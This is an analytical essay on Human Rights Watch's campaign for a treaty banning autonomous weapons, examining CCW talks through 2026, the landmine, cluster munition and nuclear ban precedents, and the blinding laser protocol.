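# Human Rights Watch's humanitarian disarmament strategy for autonomous weapons

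## What humanitarian disarmament is and how HRW expects it to work

Human Rights Watch (HRW) is an international non-governmental organisation that investigates and campaigns against human rights abuses. Since 2012 it has pressed governments to restrict autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Its method comes from a campaigning tradition that practitioners call humanitarian disarmament. Campaigners against antipersonnel landmines developed the approach in the 1990s, and others later applied it to cluster munitions (weapons that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area) and nuclear weapons.

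Humanitarian disarmament seeks to reduce the human suffering and environmental harm that arms inflict by establishing norms and putting them into practice. This definition comes from *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which works with HRW on weapons. Three features distinguish the approach: a people-centred purpose, an inclusive process, and provisions that both prevent and remedy harm.

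The purpose determines which weapons are on the agenda. Some are included because they are indiscriminate or inhumane by nature, others because of how armies use them or what they leave in the ground. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023), a brochure for newcomers, describes how the work is divided. Campaign groups document harm and supply expertise, survivors testify and lobby, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises on legal drafting. Like-minded states, meaning governments that commit to a shared treaty goal before negotiations begin, start the diplomacy and negotiate the text. To prevent harm, for example, the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines. It also gives member states ten years to clear mined land and requires international support for victims.

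Traditional arms control focuses on the relationship between military powers. The nuclear agreements of the Cold War capped American and Soviet missiles so that neither side would gain a dangerous advantage, and such a cap is of little use unless both sides accept it. Steve Goose, who directed HRW's arms division for many years, contrasted this approach with humanitarian disarmament at a Harvard conference in 2018. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Levine-Spound and Osman 2018) summarises him as putting the impact on civilians ahead of "a narrowly conceived national security interest". His colleague Mary Wareham was blunter in an interview for *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen 2019): "We don't do arms control." A humanitarian treaty can be useful even if the strongest military powers stay out. Mozambique, for example, could clear its minefields under the Mine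 Ban Treaty although the United States, Russia and China had not joined. However, the International Human Rights Clinic now advises campaigners to use security arguments as well, for instance that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal.

### The forum and the weapon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that has separate protocols on particular weapons and had 126 parties in 2022. They took up the subject in 2014 and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss the weapons and draft text.

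The CCW's members decide by consensus, which a UN legal opinion of 2005 defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority". One state can therefore block a proposal that every other state supports. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with the Harvard clinic, describes an extreme case from March 2022, when Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting because its representatives could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine. Delegates spent two days on procedure and met informally for the other three. HRW also argues that the rule favours powerful states, since they can object freely while a small state that objects may alienate an ally it needs. Defenders of the CCW value it because it includes all the major military powers, the same feature that frustrates HRW. The need for those powers' consent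 was an obstacle again in November 2026, when the convention's review conference failed to agree a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, as the ICRC (2026) noted with regret.

An autonomous weapons system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) explains that software identifies a target using data from cameras, radar or heat sensors, and the weapon then fires without an operator's approval or review. The person who switched it on has not decided exactly where, when or against what it will use force. With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, an operator picks the target and the moment. Weapons with some autonomy have existed for years, including missile defences and loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. HRW's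 topic page, *Killer Robots*, notes that these older systems worked within limits of duration, area and environment. HRW is worried about those limits loosening until nobody exercises meaningful human control.

"Meaningful human control" is the degree of human judgment over the use of force that HRW wants the law to require. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who approves whatever the system proposes. HRW began without a finished definition. In Ethik und Militär's *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2014), Goose left governments to work out the meaning at home and in joint talks, and they have not settled it. The expert group's final text of September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)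 reports that the text lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are much of what an operator would need to exercise control.

### How HRW came to the issue

HRW was one of six organisations that met in New York in October 1992 and formed the steering committee of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The campaign shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. Many of the same people and groups then campaigned against cluster munitions.

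The issue of autonomous weapons came to HRW from outside this circle. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, began calling for an international code of conduct in 2007. Two years later he and three other academics founded a committee to promote regulation. HRW and the ICRC at first rejected the issue as "too science-fiction". An internal HRW planning memo listed it in October 2011, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen report that the memo circulated in the office for about a year with no particular urgency. In March 2012 Article 36, a small group founded by two veterans of the cluster munitions campaign, became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban.

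On 19 November 2012, HRW and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a preemptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. At about the same time, a handful of organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November; Wareham, in *Passing the Baton*, remembers it as October.) The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. HRW coordinated it, and Wareham served as coordinator until March 2021, by which time it had grown to 172 organisations in 62 countries. Goose wrote that the campaign was modelled on earlier ones against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The membership of the first steering committee supports this, since seven of its eight groups had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who did.

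The political scientist Charli Carpenter, who had followed the issue since 2007, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva on the day *Losing Humanity* came out that it marked a turning point. In her research, whether HRW and the ICRC were involved explained, better than any other variable, why some weapons campaigns become prominent and others stay marginal. Such organisations lend a cause credibility, and a full report, unlike a press release, shows potential partners that they have committed staff and thought to it. Critics of armed robots had until then raised many complaints at once, including about drones. HRW narrowed the argument to the protection of civilians, the point most likely to reach military lawyers.

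Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that large organisations act as gatekeepers in this way. They mapped the links between campaign groups' websites, interviewed campaigners and traced their careers through six disarmament campaigns. In their account, a small circle of specialists moves between organisations, taking their skills with them, and a new campaign starts when an old one winds down and frees their time. They argue that HRW followed Article 36 quickly on autonomous weapons because whoever acts early controls how others will understand the issue. Similarly, they argue that HRW called for a ban because it knew how to campaign for one on humanitarian grounds, whereas regulation would have meant technical debates about degrees of autonomy and programming, in which the roboticists were the experts.

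The order of events supports their account of where the idea came from, but it doesn't show how far the campaign would have got without HRW. Small arms are a better test of whether a campaign needs HRW. Amnesty International and Oxfam set up the Control Arms coalition in 2003 without HRW, which was wary of the political risks, and the UN General Assembly adopted an Arms Trade Treaty ten years later. So a campaign can succeed without HRW. But all six campaigns in the study got started, so the study can't show how many causes failed because no large organisation took them up. The finding about skills is more troubling for HRW's strategy. If HRW chose the landmine model partly because it was good at running that kind of campaign, it still has to show that autonomous weapons are like landmines.

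### The theory of change

HRW wants a treaty for moral, legal and strategic reasons. It believes that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity because a machine cannot value a life. It also doubts that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war. These laws require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, often by reading their intentions, and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain, a judgment that a slight change in the facts can reverse. After an unlawful attack, a court might be unable to hold the operator, commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible. HRW expects an arms race, and it expects the weapons to reach governments and armed groups that have little regard for the law. It has since raised concerns about their use by police and border guards, which would threaten the rights to life, privacy and peaceful assembly. HRW argues that voluntary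 guidelines would be inadequate because they would legitimise any weapon that complied with them. A treaty could also cover development and production, whereas existing humanitarian law focuses on how armies use weapons.

At the CCW talks in July 2022, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that the weapons do not panic as people do. In 2014, Goose had conceded that nobody could prove a technical solution to the legal problems was impossible, but insisted that nobody could prove one was possible either.

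A theory of change explains how a group expects its actions to lead, step by step, to the result it wants. The four claims below are a reconstruction of HRW's theory from texts that it published, or its staff wrote, between 2014 and 2022. None of these texts sets out a theory of change under that name, though Goose's article in Ethik und Militär comes closest to stating all of it.

1. Campaigners recast a weapon as a harm to people. While diplomats treat a weapon as a matter of military usefulness, defence ministries are the experts. Landmine campaigners turned the discussion to amputees, lost farmland and overburdened hospitals, and on those subjects they had the better evidence. "We knew more than they did," Goose said of governments at the 2018 conference. With autonomous weapons HRW had no victims to point to in 2012, and it relied on legal and moral argument instead. Part of this was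 the Martens Clause, the rule that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty applies. A critic who commented on Carpenter's post thought the emphasis on civilian casualties a mistake. If the case rests on what machines cannot do, he argued, it will get bogged down in disputes about the limits of AI and end in cautious use under a code of ethics. Carpenter replied that campaigners choose the part of an argument that will work on their audience. That is a fair description of the tactic, but it leaves the objection standing: better targeting software would weaken the legal argument and leave the one from dignity untouched.

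2. A coalition of campaigners and like-minded states can negotiate without the consent of the major powers. HRW takes this from the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, the negotiations outside the CCW that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In *An Agenda for Action* Human Rights Watch asks for a process with a common purpose, decisions by vote, a firm deadline and room for small states and campaigners. The first two features do most of the work, because a government that rejects the goal may stay away but can no longer block those who share it. HRW would welcome the states that build the weapons, and tells treaty supporters not to be daunted if they decline to come. Supporters would not be short of numbers: Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global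 ban on killer robots*.

3. States can agree on a prohibition before the weapon spreads. Goose's argument is that once one country acquires autonomous weapons, others will feel they have to follow. Restrictions agreed after that point would be fragile, since an army that owns a weapon will be tempted to use it outside the permitted circumstances. He appeals to the precautionary principle, under which whoever wants to take a possibly harmful step must show that it is safe, and to the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as the best example of a preemptive treaty. The claim pulls against the first one, because a weapon that nobody has used has no victims whose stories campaigners can tell. It is also sensitive to time. Goose could write in 2014 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, whereas by September 2026 Human Rights Watch was citing growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

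4. The treaty creates stigma that also restrains states outside it. Stigma here means disapproval strong enough to make a weapon costly to use, even for a government that never signed. Goose wrote that experience had shown this effect to be powerful, and Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW's annual meeting that a treaty would help stem arms races "by stigmatizing the removal of human control". The second claim depends heavily on this one. If the states most likely to build autonomous weapons stay out of the negotiations, a treaty has to reach them through their reputation or through the governments they work with. Recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty raise the question of how durable such pressure is. There is a further difficulty peculiar to autonomous weapons. Investigators can photograph a landmine and show it to the press, but the absence of human control is a matter of software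 settings and military procedure, and the same drone may look identical with or without it.

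## Coalitions of campaigners and willing states: the Ottawa and Oslo model

The Ottawa and Oslo Processes each began after a failure in the CCW. In the mid-1990s the convention's first review conference took up antipersonnel landmines. Their effects on civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia had already led the ICRC, two UN agencies and the UN Secretary-General to support a total ban. The parties needed consensus and could agree only on a complicated protocol that restricted mines without banning them.

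As Human Rights Watch recounts in *An Agenda for Action*, 75 governments then met in Ottawa in October 1996 to plan a ban. To attend, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations. At the close, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged delegates to return at the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. Canada and a core group that included Austria, Mexico and South Africa led the work, and governments commented on the evolving text at four conferences in the first half of 1997. The final negotiations took place in Oslo that September. Governments could take part fully only if they had signed a further declaration committing them to negotiate a treaty by the end of the year, though others could observe.

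In Oslo, a substantive change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority. The United States attended and asked for a geographic exception, looser definitions and reservations that would have slowed the treaty's entry into force. Campaigners in the hall lobbied against these proposals, which failed. One American negotiator complained that campaigners had "virtually equal status inside the delegations". Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have blocked the treaty until its proposals were accepted. In December, 121 states signed the treaty without the United States.

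Norway repeated the procedure for cluster munitions. At the CCW review conference in 2006, months after Israel had used the weapons widely in Lebanon, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on them. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced that it would start its own process. In February 2007, 46 states endorsed a declaration that set a deadline of the end of 2008 for a treaty. Norway's core group drafted the text and revised it after each conference. It avoided the UN habit of printing rival options in brackets, which keeps the weakest wording in the draft until the end. States again had to endorse a declaration, the second of the process, to join the final talks in Dublin in May 2008. Dozens of survivors of mines and cluster munitions lobbied throughout. Campaigners could do nearly everything delegates did, but they could not propose formal wording or adopt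 the treaty.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows how the same approach can work through the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. In 2015 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final declaration at their review conference. The following year, 123 states voted in the Assembly to convene negotiations, which took four weeks. Campaigners had less access than in Ottawa or Oslo, since neither they nor the ICRC could enter the closed meetings where states settled the final text.

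| | Ottawa Process (landmines) | Oslo Process (cluster munitions) | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Independent, led by Canada | Independent, led by Norway | UN General Assembly |
| Voting rule on substance | Two-thirds, never used | Two-thirds, never used | Two-thirds, used to adopt the treaty |
| Months from launch | 14, to signature | 15, to adoption | 7, to adoption |
| States at the final talks | 120 | 107 | 124 |
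| Major powers absent | China, Russia | China, Russia, United States | All nuclear-armed states |

### What HRW concludes from the precedents

HRW attributes these successes to the four conditions it now wants for autonomous weapons: a common purpose, decisions by vote, an ambitious deadline and broad participation. It argues that the possibility of a vote matters even if nobody calls one, because a delegation that could lose has a reason to compromise. This is plausible but hard to check for landmines and cluster munitions, because the entry declarations had already kept out the governments most likely to object. The nuclear talks provide clearer evidence. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the final text, which would have blocked the treaty under consensus rules, but it passed with one abstention.

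All three of HRW's cases succeeded, so they can't show how often an independent process with the same features would fail. The CCW's record on landmines and cluster munitions is a useful contrast, since many of the same governments dealt with the same weapons under different rules and got much weaker results. But the participants also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. The precedents therefore show only that willing states can write a strong treaty quickly once they stop waiting for unwilling ones.

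HRW expected governments to have doubts about leaving the CCW, including that a treaty made outside the UN would lack legitimacy. It replies that UN agencies took part in both the Ottawa and Oslo processes and that the Secretary-General, as depositary of both treaties, keeps the official record of who has joined. It also points out that in 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties and the Convention on Cluster Munitions 110, compared with 126 for the CCW and between 96 and 119 for its individual protocols. The landmine figure is strong evidence for HRW's position, but the cluster munitions figure shows only that an independent treaty can attract about as many parties as a CCW protocol.

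HRW answers the worry about absent military powers by saying that any state could join the talks if it accepted their purpose. More than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of the producers and users. These shares count countries, so a state with a small stockpile counts as much as one with a vast arsenal. For nuclear weapons, HRW has to argue differently, that the absence of the nuclear-armed states removed opposition to ambitious provisions. This explains how the other states got a strong text, but the text does not bind the states that have the weapons.

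HRW's reply on security is the least convincing. HRW points out that supporters of a treaty already recognise the dangers of an arms race and of proliferation. A defence ministry is more likely to ask what happens if it gives up a weapon and its enemy does not. Listing the weapon's dangers doesn't answer that question, and may strengthen the case for keeping up with the enemy.

### The talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

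The CCW's members have advanced the talks on autonomous weapons through small changes in what they allow their experts to discuss. At the review conference of December 2021, seven years after the talks began, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 states, called for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The parties gave the experts a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. From 2024 the experts worked on a rolling text, a draft that their chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised during the talks.

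Supporters of a treaty meanwhile built a majority in New York. At least 96 states attended consultations there in May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). The consultations let governments with no delegation at the Geneva talks take part. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch said in March 2026 that states would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

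The experts agreed their final report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. Besides the references to predictability and related qualities, Human Rights Watch says the report lost all mention of design and development, ethical considerations, and any international law other than humanitarian law. Some practical obligations survived. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes provisions on limiting an attack's target types, duration and area, on being able to switch a weapon off, and on countering people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But the ICRC noted that the experts had not agreed on the content of any specific prohibition and had mostly restated general principles.

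These cuts matter for HRW's claim that campaigners can change the terms of the debate. In Geneva the discussion has moved towards compliance with existing law, on which military lawyers are the experts. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing for governments written before the last round of talks, warned that this focus might draw attention away from the broader importance of human control. The United States also has its own humanitarian argument, about reducing the danger to civilians, which it repeated in a working paper of 4 November.

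At the review conference later that month, governments disagreed about what to produce and how quickly. The American paper proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. The parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 21 November, they settled on ten days of meetings a year and a report in 2028. The experts are to write an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

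The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The 2021 mandate also used "elaborate", but for possible measures rather than an actual instrument, so the new wording is real progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A treaty's supporters also need the experts to agree by consensus on the legal form, so any government that opposes a protocol now can block the recommendation in 2028.

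### What a voting rule would change

In September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW parties, about 55 percent of the convention's 128 members. Under the consensus rule, one objection is enough to block the move. A two-thirds rule covering the whole membership would require 86 votes, so the supporters would have been 16 short.

Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the campaign's count at 98. States outside the CCW can also support a treaty, so the 98 would include two-thirds of the CCW's members only if at most 12 were non-members. Six of the 76 supporters in September were non-members. If the proportion was the same in November, about 90 of the 98 were CCW parties, just enough for two-thirds. This is an estimate, and the two counts measure slightly different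 things, since a government may favour binding rules without being ready to negotiate them immediately.

The Ottawa and Oslo Processes, however, needed the votes of only two-thirds of the states that had endorsed the goal, not two-thirds of the CCW's members. If the 98 supporters negotiated among themselves, 66 votes would be enough to adopt a text, and Russia and the United States would have no vote unless they also endorsed the goal.

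The CCW also has a majority route. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if 65 parties agree, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 supporters in September would have been enough. But states must adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still had a veto over the result.

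The General Assembly looks easier still. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against. The resolution that started the nuclear ban talks received 40 fewer votes in favour. But governments risked little by voting for this resolution, because it sent the question back to Geneva, where the opponents could block it. The 163 might not all vote to negotiate without the military powers.

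### Why no government has led a walkout

The seven states that proposed negotiations in November might form a core group, and six of them have done this before. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to the core groups for landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban. Belgium, New Zealand and Brazil had each served in one of those groups, and Panama was the only newcomer. Canada and Norway, which led the earlier walkouts, were not among the seven. Nobody has yet made an announcement like Axworthy's in 1996.

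HRW reported in 2022 that some governments had said privately that they would appear to be acting in bad faith if they started a rival process after years of asking the CCW to act. HRW told them that the goal mattered more than the forum and that work in the CCW could continue alongside other talks. It also pointed out that the principles the parties agreed in 2019 call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which does not necessarily make it the only one.

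Other governments want the military powers to take part for security reasons. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of all relevant states, including those with advanced technology, and that it preferred such rules to legally binding provisions. A treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. Governments also face a worse security climate than in 1997. ThePrint cites recent European withdrawals from the landmine treaty over Russian threats as part of the background to the Geneva talks.

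The CCW's slow progress may discourage a walkout. Each mandate has offered slightly more than the last and a report within a few years, so a government can always justify waiting. In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat who attended the November talks said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility". The landmine protocol was also a partial result, yet dissatisfaction with it set off the Ottawa Process. But that protocol was a finished text that governments could judge inadequate, and the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced one yet.

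HRW's position has shifted with these openings. In 2022 it titled a chapter "Why the CCW Has Run Its Course" and advised states to negotiate elsewhere. In 2026 it asked the CCW for a negotiating mandate, saying that the experts' text, though weakened, was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that a majority of the CCW's parties now supported them. HRW had earlier told the experts to treat their draft as a starting point and "not an end in itself". The shift is consistent with HRW's view that the forum is secondary, and it had little to lose by asking if a refusal would help persuade governments to negotiate elsewhere.

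Campaigners have issued such ultimatums before. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* described the 2021 review conference as the CCW's "final chance" to prove itself the right forum. The campaign's August 2026 briefing again called anything less than negotiations unacceptable. When the November conference offered less, Verity Coyle, HRW's deputy director for arms, called the outcome "disappointing" and said that the technology was racing ahead. Her criticism is fair, but an ultimatum puts pressure on governments only if someone is prepared to act on it. HRW still needs a state willing to convene a treaty conference, since it can't convene one itself.

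### Campaigning without many identifiable victims

The German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer questioned whether the model suits autonomous weapons. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Contemporary Security Policy, 2021), they compared the campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. They concluded that the campaign on autonomous weapons was unlikely to obtain a binding instrument because it had copied a strategy from past successes without adapting it to the new issue. A treaty can name a landmine because it is an object, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to many different weapons. In an earlier article, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they advised campaigners to put human dignity first, since the argument that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers depends on the state of the technology.

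HRW's current demands partly address the point about functions. By 2022 it was asking for bans on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control and on those that target people, and for rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under such control. Those rules would govern how an army uses a weapon, whatever its type. The campaign has had less success on dignity, at least in the CCW, where the experts' text no longer refers to ethics and has never included a ban on weapons that target people.

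The shortage of victims is harder to solve through treaty wording. Survivors gave the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns their authority, and the war in Lebanon made the harm from cluster munitions hard to ignore just as Norway was deciding whether to act. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, but ABC News reports that they have not been widely deployed. Stop Killer Robots also cites harm to civilians linked to military AI in Gaza and Iran. Much military AI only recommends targets for people to approve, so a person killed in such an attack is not necessarily the victim of an autonomous weapon as HRW defines one. Only the attacking army's records could show whether the weapon was autonomous, and the army has little reason to release them.

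The nuclear campaign suggests that a lack of recent victims need not prevent a treaty. It relied on people harmed by the bombings of 1945 and by later tests, and on experts who described what another detonation would do. Yet those campaigners could point to two cities that nuclear weapons had indisputably destroyed, and no nuclear-armed state joined their treaty. Campaigners on autonomous weapons have to persuade governments mostly by describing future harm. The CCW's members have accepted future harm as grounds for a ban only once, in the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

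## Banning a weapon before it is used: the blinding laser precedent

In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons made to blind people permanently. HRW campaigned for the protocol and has since used it as its main evidence that governments can ban a weapon before armies use it.

### How states came to ban blinding lasers

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, and tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that most governments at that conference knew nothing about the weapons and thought they were science fiction.

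The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Participants first asked whether anyone was likely to mass-produce the weapons, then studied the physics and the medicine. They also compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because governments opposed to regulation argued that a soldier was better off blind than dead. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules prohibited blinding, but most wanted a new CCW protocol. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers with eyes destroyed by gas in the First World War. The picture let campaigners show real victims of a very similar injury, which campaigners on autonomous weapons have not been able to do.

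Governments called the CCW's first review conference to strengthen its rules on landmines, and Sweden pressed them to leave room for new protocols. In August 1994, Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight". By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol. Only the United States opposed having any such protocol, but under the consensus rule its objection would have been enough to block one.

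Two products then made the danger look immediate. In spring 1995 Norinco, a Chinese arms company, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, a rifle-mounted device that could burn a retina from about 900 metres. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser programmes, including this one. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, in support of a ban, and the Pentagon reviewed its policy. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the government approved a contract for fifty of the rifle-mounted lasers on 31 August, and Perry announced the next day that the United States would support a prohibition.

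His condition was that lasers for targeting, range-finding and similar tasks stay lawful. The new American policy therefore covered only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and the negotiators in Vienna based the protocol on that phrase. France understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let an army keep a blinding laser by giving it a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the final text covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

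The protocol makes an exception for blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, though states must take feasible precautions to avoid it. A soldier who accidentally blinds someone while using a laser to measure the distance to a tank has not broken the rule. The exception also includes lasers used against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argued that blinding someone this way could not be called incidental, because a laser aimed at binoculars destroys the eye behind them without damaging the glass. The protocol bans only use and transfer. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification.

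### HRW's case for repeating the ban

In November 2015, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic addressed a memorandum, *Precedent for Preemption*, to CCW delegates. It described fully autonomous weapons as "years, not decades, away" and drew five parallels with blinding lasers.

HRW begins with the Martens Clause. Speakers in the 1990s called deliberate blinding abhorrent to the conscience of humanity, and HRW expects a similar reaction to machines that decide to kill. HRW also cites a European Parliament resolution that condemned blinding in the clause's own words, but wrongly dates it to June 1995. Doswald-Beck quotes the same passage from a resolution of 16 November, a month after states adopted the protocol. The argument was already in use before then, however, since she had made it at the ICRC's meeting in 1991.

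HRW also finds concern for civilians in both debates, though this parallel is weaker. Doswald-Beck says that officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but struggled with the idea of limiting injuries to enemy soldiers. Persuading these officials was harder because lasers were not indiscriminate. The case against lasers rested mainly on the cruelty of the injury, whereas HRW's legal case against autonomous weapons depends heavily on whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian.

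The closest parallel between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons is proliferation. The ICRC warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and its experts thought rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. HRW believes this helped persuade armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers similarly warned that autonomous weapons would become the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Software spreads even more easily than rifles. DroneXL (2026) reports a statement by the AI company Anthropic that a freelance Russian team had used its coding tool Claude Code to build software for swarms of attack drones. The software picks targets, including people, and no human can veto its choices. The case shows that a small team can now write such software, but not that anyone has used it in an attack.

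On legal clarity, HRW argues that governments can agree on a new rule while disagreeing about the old ones. India thought that existing law prohibited blinding. American military lawyers, in a memorandum reproduced in the ICRC's casebook, had found no specific rule against laser weapons. Both governments could accept a protocol that settled the question. On autonomous weapons, however, those who believe that existing law is adequate tend to treat this as a reason not to write new law.

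HRW's last parallel is that banning a weapon need not restrict legitimate uses of the same technology. Lasers still guide bombs and correct eyesight, so HRW infers that a ban on autonomous weapons would spare self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones. The comparison is convincing for civilian technology but less reassuring for armies. Protocol IV let them keep the uses of lasers they valued most, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would prohibit attacks without an operator, the capability that makes these weapons attractive to them.

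Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ. Blinding lasers are objectionable because of the injury they cause, and autonomous weapons because they lack human control. Blinding lasers are also a single type of weapon that would not have changed warfare much, while autonomous weapons are a broad class that might revolutionise it. HRW concludes that these differences strengthen the case for a ban, since a more dangerous weapon makes one more urgent. That is a good reason to want a ban, but also a reason to expect governments to refuse one, because few armies would willingly give up a weapon that could transform war.

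### Crootof's reply

Two weeks later, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2015) made much the same objection in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*. She combined her own historical analysis of weapons bans with a similar study by Sean Watts to produce twelve factors that make a ban more likely to succeed. She found that only one, the engagement of civil society, supported a ban on autonomous weapons. The others were irrelevant, were inconclusive or counted against it. The middle column summarises her assessment, and the last column covers what has changed.

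| Factor that favours a ban | Autonomous weapons in 2015 | Change by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | No, it is uniquely effective where people would die or react too slowly | Less favourable: jamming makes autonomy more useful |
| Other weapons can do the same job | Not in those situations | Little change |
| The weapon is familiar and its effects well understood | No | Slightly more favourable |
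| States have regulated it or something similar | No | Draft rules, but no treaty |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | No | No change |
| Armed forces have not adopted it | No, some already use it | Less favourable |
| It causes superfluous injury | Not necessarily | No change |
| It is inherently indiscriminate | Not necessarily | No change |
| It alarms the public and attracts campaigners | Yes | No change |
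| States are committed to regulation | Most states developing it were uninterested or opposed | More favourable overall, but not among the main opponents |
| The ban is clear and narrow | No | More favourable, though states still dispute the prohibitions |
| Others can identify violations | Extremely difficult | No change |

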